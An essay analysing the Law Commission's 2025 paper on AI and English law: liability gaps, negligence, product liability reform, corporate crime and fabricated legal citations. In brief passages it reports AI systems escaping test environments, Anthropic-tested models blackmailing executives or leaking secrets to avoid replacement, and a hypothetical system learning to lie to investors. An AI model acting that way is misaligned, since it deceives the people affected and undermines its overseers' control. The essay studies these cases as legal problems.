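# The Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper on AI: autonomy, adaptiveness and opacity as legal problems

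## The discussion paper and the three features of AI it examines

The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law*, published on 31 July 2025, examines the difficulties that artificial intelligence may cause for the existing law of England and Wales. It covers private law (claims between people or companies), criminal law and public law (the rules that bind public bodies). Most of its argument rests on three features of modern AI systems: they can act with little human input, they can change their behaviour by learning, and even their makers often cannot explain their outputs. When such a system causes harm or contributes to an official decision, a court may struggle to determine who is responsible or whether the decision was lawful.

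The Law Commission is a permanent body that Parliament created through the Law Commissions Act 1965 to keep the law under review. Its stated aim, on its *About us* page, is law that is "fair, modern, simple and as cost-effective as possible". It normally researches a subject, consults the public and then sends recommendations to Government, but it cannot change the law itself. The Ministry of Justice sponsors it, but it is an advisory body independent of government and a senior judge must lead it, according to the *Law Commission* entry on Law Wales, an official online guide to Welsh law.

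*AI and the Law* is a preliminary paper. The Law Commission calls it "intentionally high-level", less detailed than its usual publications, and makes no proposals for reform in it. Its stated purpose is to raise awareness, start a discussion and "identify those areas most in need of law reform". Courts do not have to follow it, and it is more useful as an informed list of questions than as a statement of English law on a given point.

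The Commission drew up the list because it expected AI to arise in more and more of its projects. AI had already featured in its work on automated vehicles and sexual deepfakes, and reviews of aviation autonomy and product liability were on the way. The Commission also thought that legal uncertainty was itself causing harm. If an insurer cannot tell who would be liable for an AI project, it may refuse cover, and the project then stalls or goes ahead uninsured, leaving injured people dependent on public money. Laura Burgoyne managed the small drafting team, with Michael Workman, on secondment from the law firm Steptoe, as lead lawyer and Saiba Ahuja as research assistant. The paper groups the legal issues under three themes: autonomy and adaptiveness, people's reliance on AI, and training data, which raises issues of copyright, data protection and bias.

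### What counts as AI

The Commission uses a definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, rather than entering the long-running debate over what intelligence is. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, "infers, from the input ...". These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can influence physical or virtual environments. Under the definition, systems also "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment", meaning after someone puts them to use.

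The Law Commission distinguishes today's systems from the "rule-based" AI that dominated much of the twentieth century by their autonomy and adaptiveness. Developers of rule-based systems wrote human expertise into the program as symbols and rules. For example, a program might grant a parking permit to every applicant whose address is inside a certain zone. The same input gives the same output, and anyone who doubts the result can look up the rule. In machine learning, developers instead set up a way for a model to improve at a task as it processes data. Large language models such as GPT and Claude are trained this way on huge quantities of text, and nobody wrote the rules by which they turn a question into an answer.

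The definition is broader than the Commission's use of it. *What is AI?*, the OECD explanation that the Commission cites, also counts knowledge-based systems with hand-written rules as AI. A system can therefore meet the definition with hardly any autonomy and no adaptiveness, so establishing that a harmful product "was AI" settles very little. The OECD says it deliberately left liability out of the definition.

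### Autonomy, adaptiveness and opacity

Autonomy is an AI system's ability to pursue objectives with limited or no human input, control or oversight. The Law Commission gives the example of a person telling an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps, to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into parts, picks a destination, searches for rooms within the budget, buys the flights through a web browser and saves the boarding passes. It might haggle over the room with the hotel's own AI agent. The customer asked for a holiday but did not choose the hotel or its price. In the Commission's more troubling example, the agents of two competing companies collude on prices without either company knowing.

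The Commission's description of the technology is out of date on one point. It wrote that AI models cannot "check" their answers "based on an understanding of the world". By November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had described agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). By then, AI systems were also writing mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Whether or not such systems understand the world, they can act alone for long periods, and where a checking program exists they can produce answers that pass it.

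Adaptiveness is a more difficult concept. The Law Commission defines it as the ability to learn and evolve, and so to change outputs over time. Its example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat professional players of the board game Go. AlphaGo improved by playing games, many against versions of itself, and nobody taught it its strategies. In one match it made a move that expert observers thought unwise but that turned out to be good.

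AlphaGo is a poor example of what the OECD means by adaptiveness, because it mainly shows learning before use. The OECD's wording concerns change after deployment, and its examples are a speech recogniser that adjusts to one person's voice and a music recommender that learns a listener's taste. A model can stop learning on the day of its release and still surprise people. The difference matters to a court because a fault in a fixed system was present at release, where better testing might have found it, whereas a system that changed afterwards is no longer the one that was tested. The OECD makes the same point for regulators, noting that later adaptation may invalidate safety assurances that held at deployment, and that it is much harder to give an assurance covering every future version under all possible data. It suggests building automated tests into the adaptation process, which would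 partly ease the problem.

Even "change after deployment" covers several different events. Suppose the holiday agent booked a refundable room in March, but in June it books a non-refundable one and the customer loses the money. The travel firm may have retrained the model on its own booking records, which alters the numbers inside the model. The company that provides the underlying model may have replaced it with a new version, perhaps without the travel firm noticing. The agent may have a memory, a store of notes from past sessions that the software feeds back to the model, and one note may record a remark from April that the customer likes a bargain. Or the customer may have typed "as cheap as possible" at the start of the June conversation, and the agent adjusted to that for the rest of the conversation. It is also possible that nothing changed, because language models usually choose their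 words partly at random and can treat the same request differently on two days.

A lawyer needs to know which of these happened because each involves a different person and a different record. If the travel firm retrained the system, the lawyer would look to the firm, which chose to do it and could have tested the result before putting the system back into service. If the provider updated it, the lawyer would look to the provider and its version history, and the travel firm can fairly say that it could not test a change it did not know about. If a stored note or a typed instruction changed the agent's behaviour, the lawyer would look to the memory file or the transcript, and to whoever decided how much weight the agent should give to such things. An expert witness who reports only that "the system adapted" does not give the court enough information to distinguish these cases.

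Reform proposals have begun to depend on these differences. The Law Commission's consultation *Product liability*, which opened on 8 October 2026, provisionally proposes to treat AI systems as products and to clarify who is liable when a product is substantially modified after supply. It would also restart the long-stop, the final deadline for bringing a claim, when a producer makes such a modification. A provider's update could plausibly count as a substantial modification, but a sentence typed by a customer is very unlikely to.

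Opacity, the last of the three features, is the difficulty of explaining how or why an AI system produced an output. The Law Commission attributes it to secrecy and to the mathematics of the models. *State v Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case, is an example of secrecy. The sentencing court relied in part on a risk score from a program called COMPAS, and the offender could not examine the program's method because it was a trade secret. The mathematics is a problem because a modern model is such a large function that even experts with full access to it may be unable to find the reasons for a given output. The Commission quotes Anthropic's admission about large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

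The two causes of opacity, secrecy and complexity, call for different remedies. A court order or a well-drafted contract can overcome secrecy, because somebody is withholding information they have. Disclosure helps much less with complexity, and a claimant may fight for months to see inside a model and then learn little from it. Asking the model to explain its output does not solve this, because the explanation may be unreliable. In its endnotes, the Commission records an objection from the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who ask whether critics apply a double standard, since nobody can read a person's reasons from their brain cells either. That is true, but a court can question a person and compare the answers with other evidence of how they reached the decision.

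Not everyone treats the three features separately. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, consulted in early 2026 on a draft statement of how private law deals with harm from AI. CMS's *UKJT consultation* reports that the draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", and used the word "autonomous" to cover unpredictable outputs, opaque reasoning and the user's limited control. This definition is simpler, but it does not treat change after deployment as a separate feature.

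### The liability gap

The Commission's central argument starts from the fact that AI systems have no legal personality, the status of holding rights and duties in law, so nobody can prosecute or sue one. A prosecutor or claimant must instead find a person or company to hold liable, and there may be many candidates: whoever supplied the data, developed the model, built it into other software, sold the product or used it. They must then prove that the chosen candidate meets the legal tests, such as whether its conduct caused the harm, whether it could have foreseen the harm and, for many crimes, what it knew. This is harder the more the system decided by itself and the more it has changed since anyone last tested it, and opacity may make the evidence unavailable. The result may be a liability gap, a harm for which no person or company is liable.

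The Law Commission writes that autonomy and adaptiveness could create liability gaps but will not necessarily do so. It finds it hard to predict where gaps would arise, though it considers them most likely with highly autonomous and adaptive systems, and it uses hypothetical cases to show how one might occur. It does not assume that a gap is always a defect. The law already leaves many harms without a liable party. For example, a driver who takes every reasonable care can injure someone and owe nothing. The Commission is concerned with whether a particular gap is unsatisfactory given the purposes for which the law imposes liability.

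The paper's argument is weakest where it suggests that autonomy loosens the link between a system's actions and everyone who might be responsible for them. The UKJT took a different view in its final statement of July 2026. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it said that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does in its autonomous mode. This makes sense, because if the user controlled little, the designer controlled more, so autonomy moves responsibility up the supply chain rather than removing it. The UKJT expects ordinary contract and tort law (the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence) to govern most cases, and thinks English law is flexible enough for the new ones, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

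This is a serious answer to the Commission, whose lead lawyer, Workman, sat in the expert group that the UKJT's drafters consulted. But it is only a partial one, because Lavy, Munden and colleagues, in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, deal only with unintended harm in private law, not with crime or public decisions. Their statement also does not bind the courts. In September 2026, the members of both Houses of Parliament on the Joint Committee on Human Rights were less confident. They concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that people harmed by AI will sometimes get no redress. They blame patchy regulation and the freedom of powerful developers to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. These problems have little to do with autonomy and would exist even if every AI system were perfectly predictable.

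The Law Commission closes with the "perhaps radical" option of granting AI systems legal personality. Legal systems have already given some form of personality to companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand, each with different rights and duties. The arguments the Commission lists in favour are that personality could fill liability gaps, that developers shielded from liability might innovate more, and that a system which can be liable has an incentive to behave safely. The arguments against are that developers might hide behind such systems to escape reasonable accountability, and that it would be complicated to let an AI system hold the money and assets that would make it worth suing. The Commission doubts that any current system is advanced enough to warrant the step, and notes that a court would still need a standard of care to apply. Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University,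 whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), observes that fault-based law can hold natural and legal persons to standards of behaviour but cannot do so with products. Personality would remove that obstacle, but the usual standard in professional negligence, that of a reasonable professional in the same circumstances, fits badly with a system that outperforms people at some tasks and does worse than them at others.

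## Claims for damages when an AI system causes unexpected harm

Nobody can sue an AI system, so an injured person has to claim against one of the people or companies behind it. If the two have a contract, its terms will usually decide who pays. Without one, the main route is the tort of negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them, and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person in its position would have taken. The claimant must also prove that the breach caused the harm and that harm of that kind was reasonably foreseeable.

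English courts do not appear to have applied these tests to an AI failure yet. The fullest prediction of what they would do is the UKJT's final Legal Statement, published on 7 July 2026. The Legal Statement keeps the draft's definition of AI and finds "no conceptual reason" why negligence law cannot cover harm from AI. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team "deliberately avoided" giving an opinion on what the law should be. The statement therefore does not answer the Law Commission's question of whether a particular liability gap is acceptable.

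### Duty of care in a long supply chain

The Law Commission illustrates the problem of duty with a medical example. A healthcare provider hires a company to build a system that reads scans. The company obtains a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt, and trains it further on medical data. A specialist firm helps the provider collect and prepare the data, and another firm may write the surrounding software. The provider's staff then use the system, and a wrong result harms a patient.

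The provider very probably owes the patient a duty of care, but it may not have been careless, since it bought a tested system and used it as intended. If anyone was careless, it may have been the data firm, but it is much less clear that the firm owes a duty to a patient it will never meet. Courts consider how close the defendant was to the victim and how much control it had over the harm. The provider is close to the patient and could stop using the system, but had little influence over its design. The data firm is remote from the patient, though its choice of scans may have determined what the system can recognise.

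In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a manufacturer can owe a duty to a consumer who bought nothing from it. The UKJT applies the same idea to AI by asking what each firm could foresee. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the company that built the scan reader may owe a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, that radiologists would struggle to spot them, and that the errors would cause harm.

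Foundation model developers are better protected. Whittaker, a member of the UKJT's expert group, writes in the summary *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that they are unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. But many uses of these models are foreseeable, and any chatbot developer would struggle to argue that it could not foresee distressed people confiding in its product. In *Raine v OpenAI*, which was still before the Californian courts in July 2026, the claimants say that ChatGPT encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI owed a duty to build in protection for vulnerable users. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times.

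The patient in the medical example may not need to sue the remote firms. A hospital owes its patients a "non-delegable" duty, which it cannot escape by handing the work to someone else. An NHS trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer of a defective diagnostic tool, though it can claim a contribution from the developer afterwards (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026). This largely solves the problem in the Commission's example. However, such duties are rare, and in the leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the rule made a body answer for the negligence of whoever did the work on its behalf. If nobody in the supply chain was negligent, the patient may still lose.

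Once a duty exists, the court asks what a careful defendant would have done. When a system has learned its behaviour from data, there may be no careless line of code, so the UKJT expects courts to examine the training data and the testing, and to ask whether the defendant chose the model with reasonable care and should have used AI at all. Robolawyer (2026), a blog for technology start-ups, describes an example from the draft statement in which a company skips real-world tests and its factory robot then fails to recognise a wheelchair user. That company would probably be in breach. But Mandagere notes that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict.

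Because an adaptive system can change after release, the inquiry into whether the company took care also covers what it did after that date. A careful company that retrains its system would test it again, or at least monitor it in use, and a claimant will want to know whether the company did so.

### Proving that the breach caused the harm

Under the basic test of factual causation, the claimant must prove that the harm would not have happened "but for" the defendant's breach. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. A claimant who shows a 51% probability normally recovers in full, and one who shows 49% recovers nothing.

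Opacity makes the test difficult to apply because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the carelessness. Suppose the data firm in the medical example carelessly left out most scans of patients under 40, and the system then missed a tumour in a patient of 35. The patient has to show that a system trained on the full set would probably have found it. Even the developer may be unable to tell by inspecting the model. An expert could instead train ten new versions with the missing scans put back and run the patient's scan through each. If seven versions find the tumour, the patient has good evidence of causation, but if only four do, the claim will probably fail, even though the firm's carelessness may well have mattered.

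An experiment like this would be expensive. It would also require the original data, the training method and the foundation model, all of which their owners may protect as trade secrets. The Law Commission treats expert fees and trade secrets as practical rather than strictly legal problems, but either can prevent someone from bringing a sound claim.

The UKJT is more hopeful about the evidence and expects experts to fill some gaps by experiment. The law firm Mills & Reeve suggests re-running the prompts under different scenarios, which is cheap and could work well against a user who gave a chatbot careless instructions. It is less useful against a developer, because it shows how the existing system behaves, not how a carefully built one would have behaved. It also requires someone to have kept the version of the system that caused the harm.

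Claimants get some help from *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010) if the defendant failed to keep records it should have kept. When a defendant's breach has made proof difficult, the court views the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically, so a developer that should have logged a system's inputs could not benefit from the missing log. But even a complete log of an opaque model's inputs and outputs may not explain why a particular input led to a particular output.

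The UKJT suggests that a court "might" take a different approach to causation when it is impossible to know what an opaque AI system would otherwise have done. It draws on *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*, a case about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after exposure under more than one employer. Scientists could not show which exposure was responsible. The House of Lords held that it was enough for a claimant to show that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk.

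The comparison with *Fairchild* is imperfect because a person harmed by an opaque model may be unable to show that anyone's carelessness was connected to the output. In *Fairchild*, everyone knew that asbestos had caused the disease, and the only question was whose asbestos it was. Courts have also kept the *Fairchild* exception narrow, partly because it can make a defendant pay for harm it did not cause.

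The final statement adds another principle, "material contribution to damage", which applies when several wrongdoers together cause a single harm. In its example, two waste plants, one run by people and one by an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. Suppose instead that three plants each discharge 40 units and the fish die at 70. No plant could have killed the fish alone, and they would have died even if any one plant had discharged nothing, so each owner could say that its breach made no difference. The law can still hold all three liable because each made a material contribution. This could help when several firms in an AI supply chain were careless, but it does little about opacity. The amount each plant discharged is known in the river example, but nobody may know what a gap in the training data contributed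 to a missed tumour.

Lavy accepted that on causation "absolute certainty might await the outcome of cases", but told the Law Gazette that the gap was more theoretical than real, because courts had found ways to deal with causation in the mesothelioma claims. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) was less satisfied. Its response to the draft asked for more attention to the difficulties of vulnerable claimants and to cases with no obvious human fault, such as those involving defects in training data or unpredictable "decision pathways". APIL's argument is stronger for now, because a claimant must decide whether to pay for an expert before anyone knows if a court will relax the test, and few people can afford to bring the first case.

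### The robot that injures an infant

A defendant may also argue that the system's output was something nobody predicted, and so was an intervening cause that broke the chain of causation between the breach and the harm. This argument looks weak for most AI systems, because an intervening cause is supposed to be unconnected with the defendant's conduct, and the output came from a system the defendant built or chose to use. The UKJT compares an autonomous system to a child, whose actions do not usually break the chain even when they are deliberate. It thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*).

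The UKJT thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer had the power to prevent the misuse but didn't use it. A claimant who ignored the system's warnings may lose part of the damages for contributory negligence, but never all of them.

The Law Commission uses a hypothetical domestic robot to explore foreseeability. The robot cleans and does minor repairs without supervision. Its makers designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, followed every applicable standard, and found no injuries in an enormous number of tests. In one home, it injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody can tell whether it misidentified the child as rubbish or calculated that stopping the child from making a mess would keep the house cleaner.

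The makers could argue that they had no reason to foresee this, but that argument would probably fail. In negligence, even a very small risk can be reasonably foreseeable, and the kind of harm must be foreseeable but not the exact way it happened. A machine that moves around the same rooms as a baby could foreseeably hurt the baby, whatever the cause.

An accident that astonishes one family can be routine for the manufacturer. Suppose, for illustration, that household robots injure someone once in every 10 million operating hours, and that a manufacturer has 100,000 of them in use, each for 500 hours a year. Each household faces a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000, while the manufacturer can expect five injuries a year across 50 million hours of use. If the injuries occur independently, the chance of a year without one is less than 1%. Tests could easily miss a danger of this size, because a million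 hours of testing would have a 90% chance of producing no injuries. The manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without an injury to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than one in 10 million.

The Commission sees a problem if everyone knows that these systems behave in surprising ways. In that case "unexpected outcomes are expected", and perhaps every harm the systems cause is foreseeable, so a foreseeability test would no longer exclude any of them.

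Some kinds of harm are still hard to foresee from a given machine. It is foreseeable that a cleaning robot may break a child's arm, but hardly anyone would foresee it persuading its owner to sell the house. Foreseeability limits liability much less for a general-purpose chatbot, which might foreseeably do most of the harm that conversation can do. The result also depends on how broadly a judge describes the kind of harm. The UKJT's phrase "acts of the kind in question" could make it easier for defendants to avoid liability if a court took it literally, since a robot treating a baby as rubbish is much harder to foresee than a robot injuring one.

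Foreseeability will seldom defeat a claim for ordinary physical injury, so the main dispute will be about breach. The law does not require people to guard against every foreseeable risk. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball struck a woman on the road outside a ground. The House of Lords held that the club was not liable because balls reached the road so rarely that a reasonable club could disregard the danger.

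A manufacturer that expects five injuries a year could not dismiss the risk so easily, and a court would ask what else it could have done. Suppose a £20 sensor would have prevented four of the five. Fitting it to all 100,000 robots would have cost £2 million, or £100,000 for each injury avoided if the robots last five years, so leaving it out would look careless. But if no reasonable precaution would have helped, and it was reasonable to sell the robot at all, the manufacturer did not breach its duty and the infant's family gets nothing in negligence. Lavy acknowledged this gap too, noting that a system can cause harm even though deploying it was reasonable.

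### Strict liability and the proposals of October 2026

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 avoids the problem of breach by making producers strictly liable for personal injury and some property damage caused by defective products. The claimant does not have to prove fault, but must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. The infant's family would therefore not need to show what a careful manufacturer would have done, but they would still have to prove a defect in a robot whose behaviour nobody can explain. The Law Commission says that the few reported cases suggest significant hurdles in complex technical claims.

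The Act may not help the patient at all. It covers AI inside a physical object, but a court is unlikely to treat pure software as "goods", according to Whittaker. If the robot and an online scan reader contained the same faulty model, the infant's family could use the Act and the patient probably could not. This difference seems hard to justify. When someone raised the point at the UKJT's consultation event in January 2026, the panel thought such a large change was a matter for Parliament, Robolawyer reports.

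The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) asked, among other things, whether to widen the definition of "product" to include software. The Commission provisionally proposes to do so in a consultation that closes on 14 January 2027. The new definition would cover software and AI systems, whether they come inside a physical object or over the internet, and a download would count as supply. This would remove the distinction between the infant's claim and the patient's, though neither claim would be easy to prove.

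A separate Law Commission proposal would introduce a rebuttable presumption of defect, together with a risk-sharing mechanism, in cases of "exceptional evidential difficulties". The court would assume the product was defective unless the defendant proved otherwise. This proposal deals most directly with opacity, because the manufacturer would have to explain how the system worked or show that it was safe enough. Much will depend on what counts as exceptional. If opacity alone is enough, the presumption could apply to most claims about modern AI; otherwise, claimants may need an expert just to show that they qualify.

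The proposals on substantial modification after supply respond to adaptiveness. Such a modification by the producer would restart the long-stop deadline, which is currently ten years and would rise to 25 for harm that stays hidden for a long time. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the robot's model in the ninth year and the new model causes an injury in the eleventh. The claim could be out of time at present, but would be in time under the proposal if the update was substantial. A robot that gradually changes by learning one household's habits is a harder case, because it is unclear whether its producer has modified anything.

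The Commission would also make long supply chains easier to deal with by adding online marketplaces, fulfilment service providers (firms that store and send out goods for others) and producers' UK authorised representatives to the list of those who may be liable. This matters when the developer is abroad. The change would not stop a powerful developer from using its contracts to pass the cost to the businesses that deploy its systems, a practice the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained of.

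The proposals would also extend the types of damage covered to include the loss or corruption of data, and would introduce a new framework for psychiatric harm. They would not cover purely financial loss, so a customer whose holiday agent booked the wrong room would still have to rely on contract or negligence.

Businesses have grounds to object to some of this. The developer of an opaque model may be no better able than the claimant to explain an output, and a presumption it cannot rebut would make it pay for harm its product may not have caused. But someone has to bear the loss when the cause cannot be established. One purpose of the present regime is to put liability on those best able to reduce harm and insure against it, and a developer can test its system, keep logs and buy insurance far more easily than a patient can.

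A better objection to the proposal on updates is that restarting the deadline after a substantial modification may discourage producers from making large safety improvements to old products. The Commission could address this by limiting the new period to harm that the modification caused.

Businesses can also argue that reform is unnecessary. Whittaker welcomes the UKJT's statement as a sign that the common law can adapt without "hasty or prescriptive legislation", although he accepts that Parliament may have to deal with pure software. The law firm Freshfields is somewhat reassured by the terms of reference, in which the Commission undertook to consider the promotion of innovation. The Commission would also keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products. These include the "state of the art" defence, which protects a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with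 the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That may often be true of a highly opaque system, so the defence could deprive claimants of much of the presumption's benefit.

Companies that also sell in the European Union will face similar rules sooner. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, updates and AI, and member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 (Weightmans, *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*). In England and Wales, the Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate. The Government has promised to build on the review by consulting in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*).

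## What people who use AI must know and check

Negligence depends on how the defendant behaved, but for most crimes the prosecution must also prove the defendant's state of mind, such as knowing a fact or intending a result. When an AI system causes the harm, the prosecution must still prove that a person had that state of mind, but the person may have had no idea what the system was doing.

### A company whose AI lies to investors

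The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system write to investors without anyone reading the messages first. The system learns that investors are more likely to sign up if it makes false statements about the company's products, so it makes them. No employee told the system to do this or knows that it is happening.

Under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, it is a crime to make a false statement to induce someone to enter into certain investment agreements. The defendant must have known that the statement was false or been reckless about whether it was. They must also have intended to induce the agreement or been reckless about whether the statement might do so. Inducement would be easy to prove here because the company uses the system to win investors, so the dispute would be about falsity.

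A prosecution that had to prove knowledge would probably fail, because nobody at the company read the messages. But courts can treat people as knowing something if they deliberately ignored the obvious. This could apply to a sales director who received a complaint about a false promise and told staff not to look into it. A company that never checked is harder to convict this way.

Recklessness requires less. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop, expecting the fire to burn itself out, but it spread to the building. The House of Lords quashed their arson convictions. It held that a defendant is reckless only if they are actually aware of a risk and taking it is unreasonable in the circumstances known to them. It is not enough that a sensible adult would have seen the danger.

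The Commission thinks recklessness may also be hard to prove. The company did not know of any particular false statement. If the system had tested well, its managers might not have foreseen that it would produce false statements, or might have thought this so unlikely that the risk seemed reasonable.

This understates the prosecution's case. Section 89 concerns whether a statement is false, whatever made the system produce it. The managers may never have imagined a system that learns to deceive, but they had very probably heard that language models make things up, which the Commission later calls "well-known". Anyone who knows that some messages may contain invented facts is aware of a risk that they are false.

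The prosecution would still have to prove that taking the risk was unreasonable, and the cost of checking would matter. Suppose the system sends 20,000 messages a month, 60 of which contain a serious falsehood. A random sample of 1,000 messages would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 60. A company asking people for their savings would struggle to explain why it never took such a sample. It would also need to repeat the sampling as the system learned.

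As more cases of AI agents misbehaving become public, it also becomes harder for people who use AI to deny that they knew of this more exotic risk. The Commission describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave 16 models access to email and sensitive information at a fictional company. When the company planned to replace the models or changed its objectives, some blackmailed executives or leaked secrets to competitors, even when expressly told not to. A parliamentary committee later described further cases, in which AI agents escaped from test environments.

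*R v G* requires proof that the defendant was personally aware of the risk. A jury could infer this awareness from the defendant's job, the supplier's warnings or an internal email about the Anthropic experiment. The inference is strong against the head of risk at a bank and much weaker against the owner of a small firm who bought the system from a salesman.

Awkwardly, a company that samples its messages will also discover the falsehoods under this test and have to act on them, while one that never checks may remain honestly ignorant. The rule about deliberately avoiding the truth only helps if someone already suspected it.

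Even if somebody was reckless, the prosecution must attribute that person's state of mind to the company. A company used to be criminally liable only if the offender represented its "directing mind and will", usually someone near the top. HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* explains that the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed the test for economic crimes, making a company liable if a senior manager committed the offence. When the Commission published its paper, a bill to extend the new test to every offence was still before Parliament.

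That bill became the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and the relevant section came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The senior manager must have been acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Whether someone is a senior manager depends on their function, not their title, and the definition includes people who play a significant role in decisions about a substantial part of the organisation's activities (Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026*). A head of investor relations could well qualify.

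But the new Act does little to help the prosecution in the Commission's example, because a senior manager must still have committed the offence. If no senior manager was aware of the risk, there is no guilty mind to attribute to the company. English criminal law does not normally combine what several people knew, so it may not help that an engineer noticed a strange jump in sales while a junior employee was reading complaints. The prosecution would also have to show that the manager "made" statements that a machine wrote and sent. The Commission assumes that the company made them, but a manager who never saw them has a stronger argument for denying having made them.

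A company can also commit an offence by failing to prevent fraud by an employee or another person associated with it. But an AI system is not a person in law, so its false statements alone would not trigger that offence. To stop companies benefiting from not checking their AI systems' output, Parliament could create a similar offence for false statements by automated systems, with a defence for companies that had reasonable checks in place.

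The Commission cites the legal academic Mark Dsouza, who argued in *Don't Panic* (2021) that the criminal law can already deal with AI, at least in the medium term. His view is plausible for most cases, since people who deliberately use AI to commit fraud are guilty under existing law, and those who ignore warnings are probably reckless. It is less persuasive for systems that can run for weeks without supervision, which hardly existed in 2021.

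The investors might still receive compensation. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the UKJT's view that a business cannot avoid legal responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information. The gap is therefore mainly in punishment, and it is sometimes the right result, because a manager who tested the system properly, sampled its messages and was still misled by it does not deserve a criminal record.

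### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

Professionals can be careless without being aware of any risk. The clearest example is a lawyer who trusts an AI system's legal research. The leading decision is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which two judges heard cases involving two sets of lawyers together.

Frederick Ayinde was challenging a council's failure to house him while it reviewed a decision that he was not in priority need. In a written argument, his barrister cited five authorities that did not exist (Regan (2025), in *The insider*). The barrister also claimed that the Housing Act 1996 required the council to house him during the review, when the Act provides only that a council "may" do so. The court made no finding that AI had produced the citations, but it found that the barrister could have checked them on the National Archives website or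 in a library, and had given no coherent explanation (Forsters' *The age of automation*).

In the other case, a claim for damages against Qatar National Bank, the solicitor relied on research his client had done with publicly available AI tools, and did not check it (Burges Salmon's *Professional conduct and AI*).

The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before advising a client or going to court. The same duty applies to a lawyer who relies on somebody else's AI research, just as it would if a trainee had done the work. The judges also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to make sure their lawyers comply, and the court will ask in future cases whether they did.

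A court can publicly criticise the lawyer, make a costs order, strike out the case, refer the lawyer to a regulator, start contempt proceedings or refer the matter to the police. Contempt carries up to two years in prison. Deliberately using false material to interfere with justice can amount to perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. The judges thought public criticism alone would rarely be enough. They will also consider whether the lawyer gave a prompt and truthful explanation.

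Contempt requires the lawyer to have known that the material was false, or to have lacked an honest belief that it was true, so negligence is not enough. The court did not start contempt proceedings in either case, as Kher notes in the *New Law Journal*, but it referred the solicitor in the Qatar National Bank case to his regulator. In Ayinde's case, an earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay wasted costs and referred both to their regulators, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2025).

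This is an easy case for the law because the duty is clear and checking is quick. A lawyer can look up 20 citations in under an hour, in a database independent of the AI system, to see whether each case exists. Reading the cases to confirm that they support the argument takes longer, but lawyers have always had to do that. Even if every citation is genuine, the advice could still be wrong because the system left out the best case for the other side.

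The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, has since considered whether lawyers should have to declare their use of AI. Its working group's final report of October 2026 makes 15 recommendations, including a new practice direction (instructions that supplement the court rules). The report rejects any general requirement for lawyers to declare AI use in statements of case, skeleton arguments and other advocacy documents, or to name the tools they used (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*). It also rejects requiring parties to get permission to use AI (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*). Lawyers would remain responsible for what they submit.

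The working group would set stricter rules for evidence. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. Experts could use AI for the substance of a report, but would have to disclose that use in enough detail for the court and the other side to test the evidence (Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026)).

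The distinction makes sense because a judge can look up a case that a lawyer cites, but nobody can look up what a witness remembers. If an AI system made a hesitant recollection sound certain, the other side might never find out.

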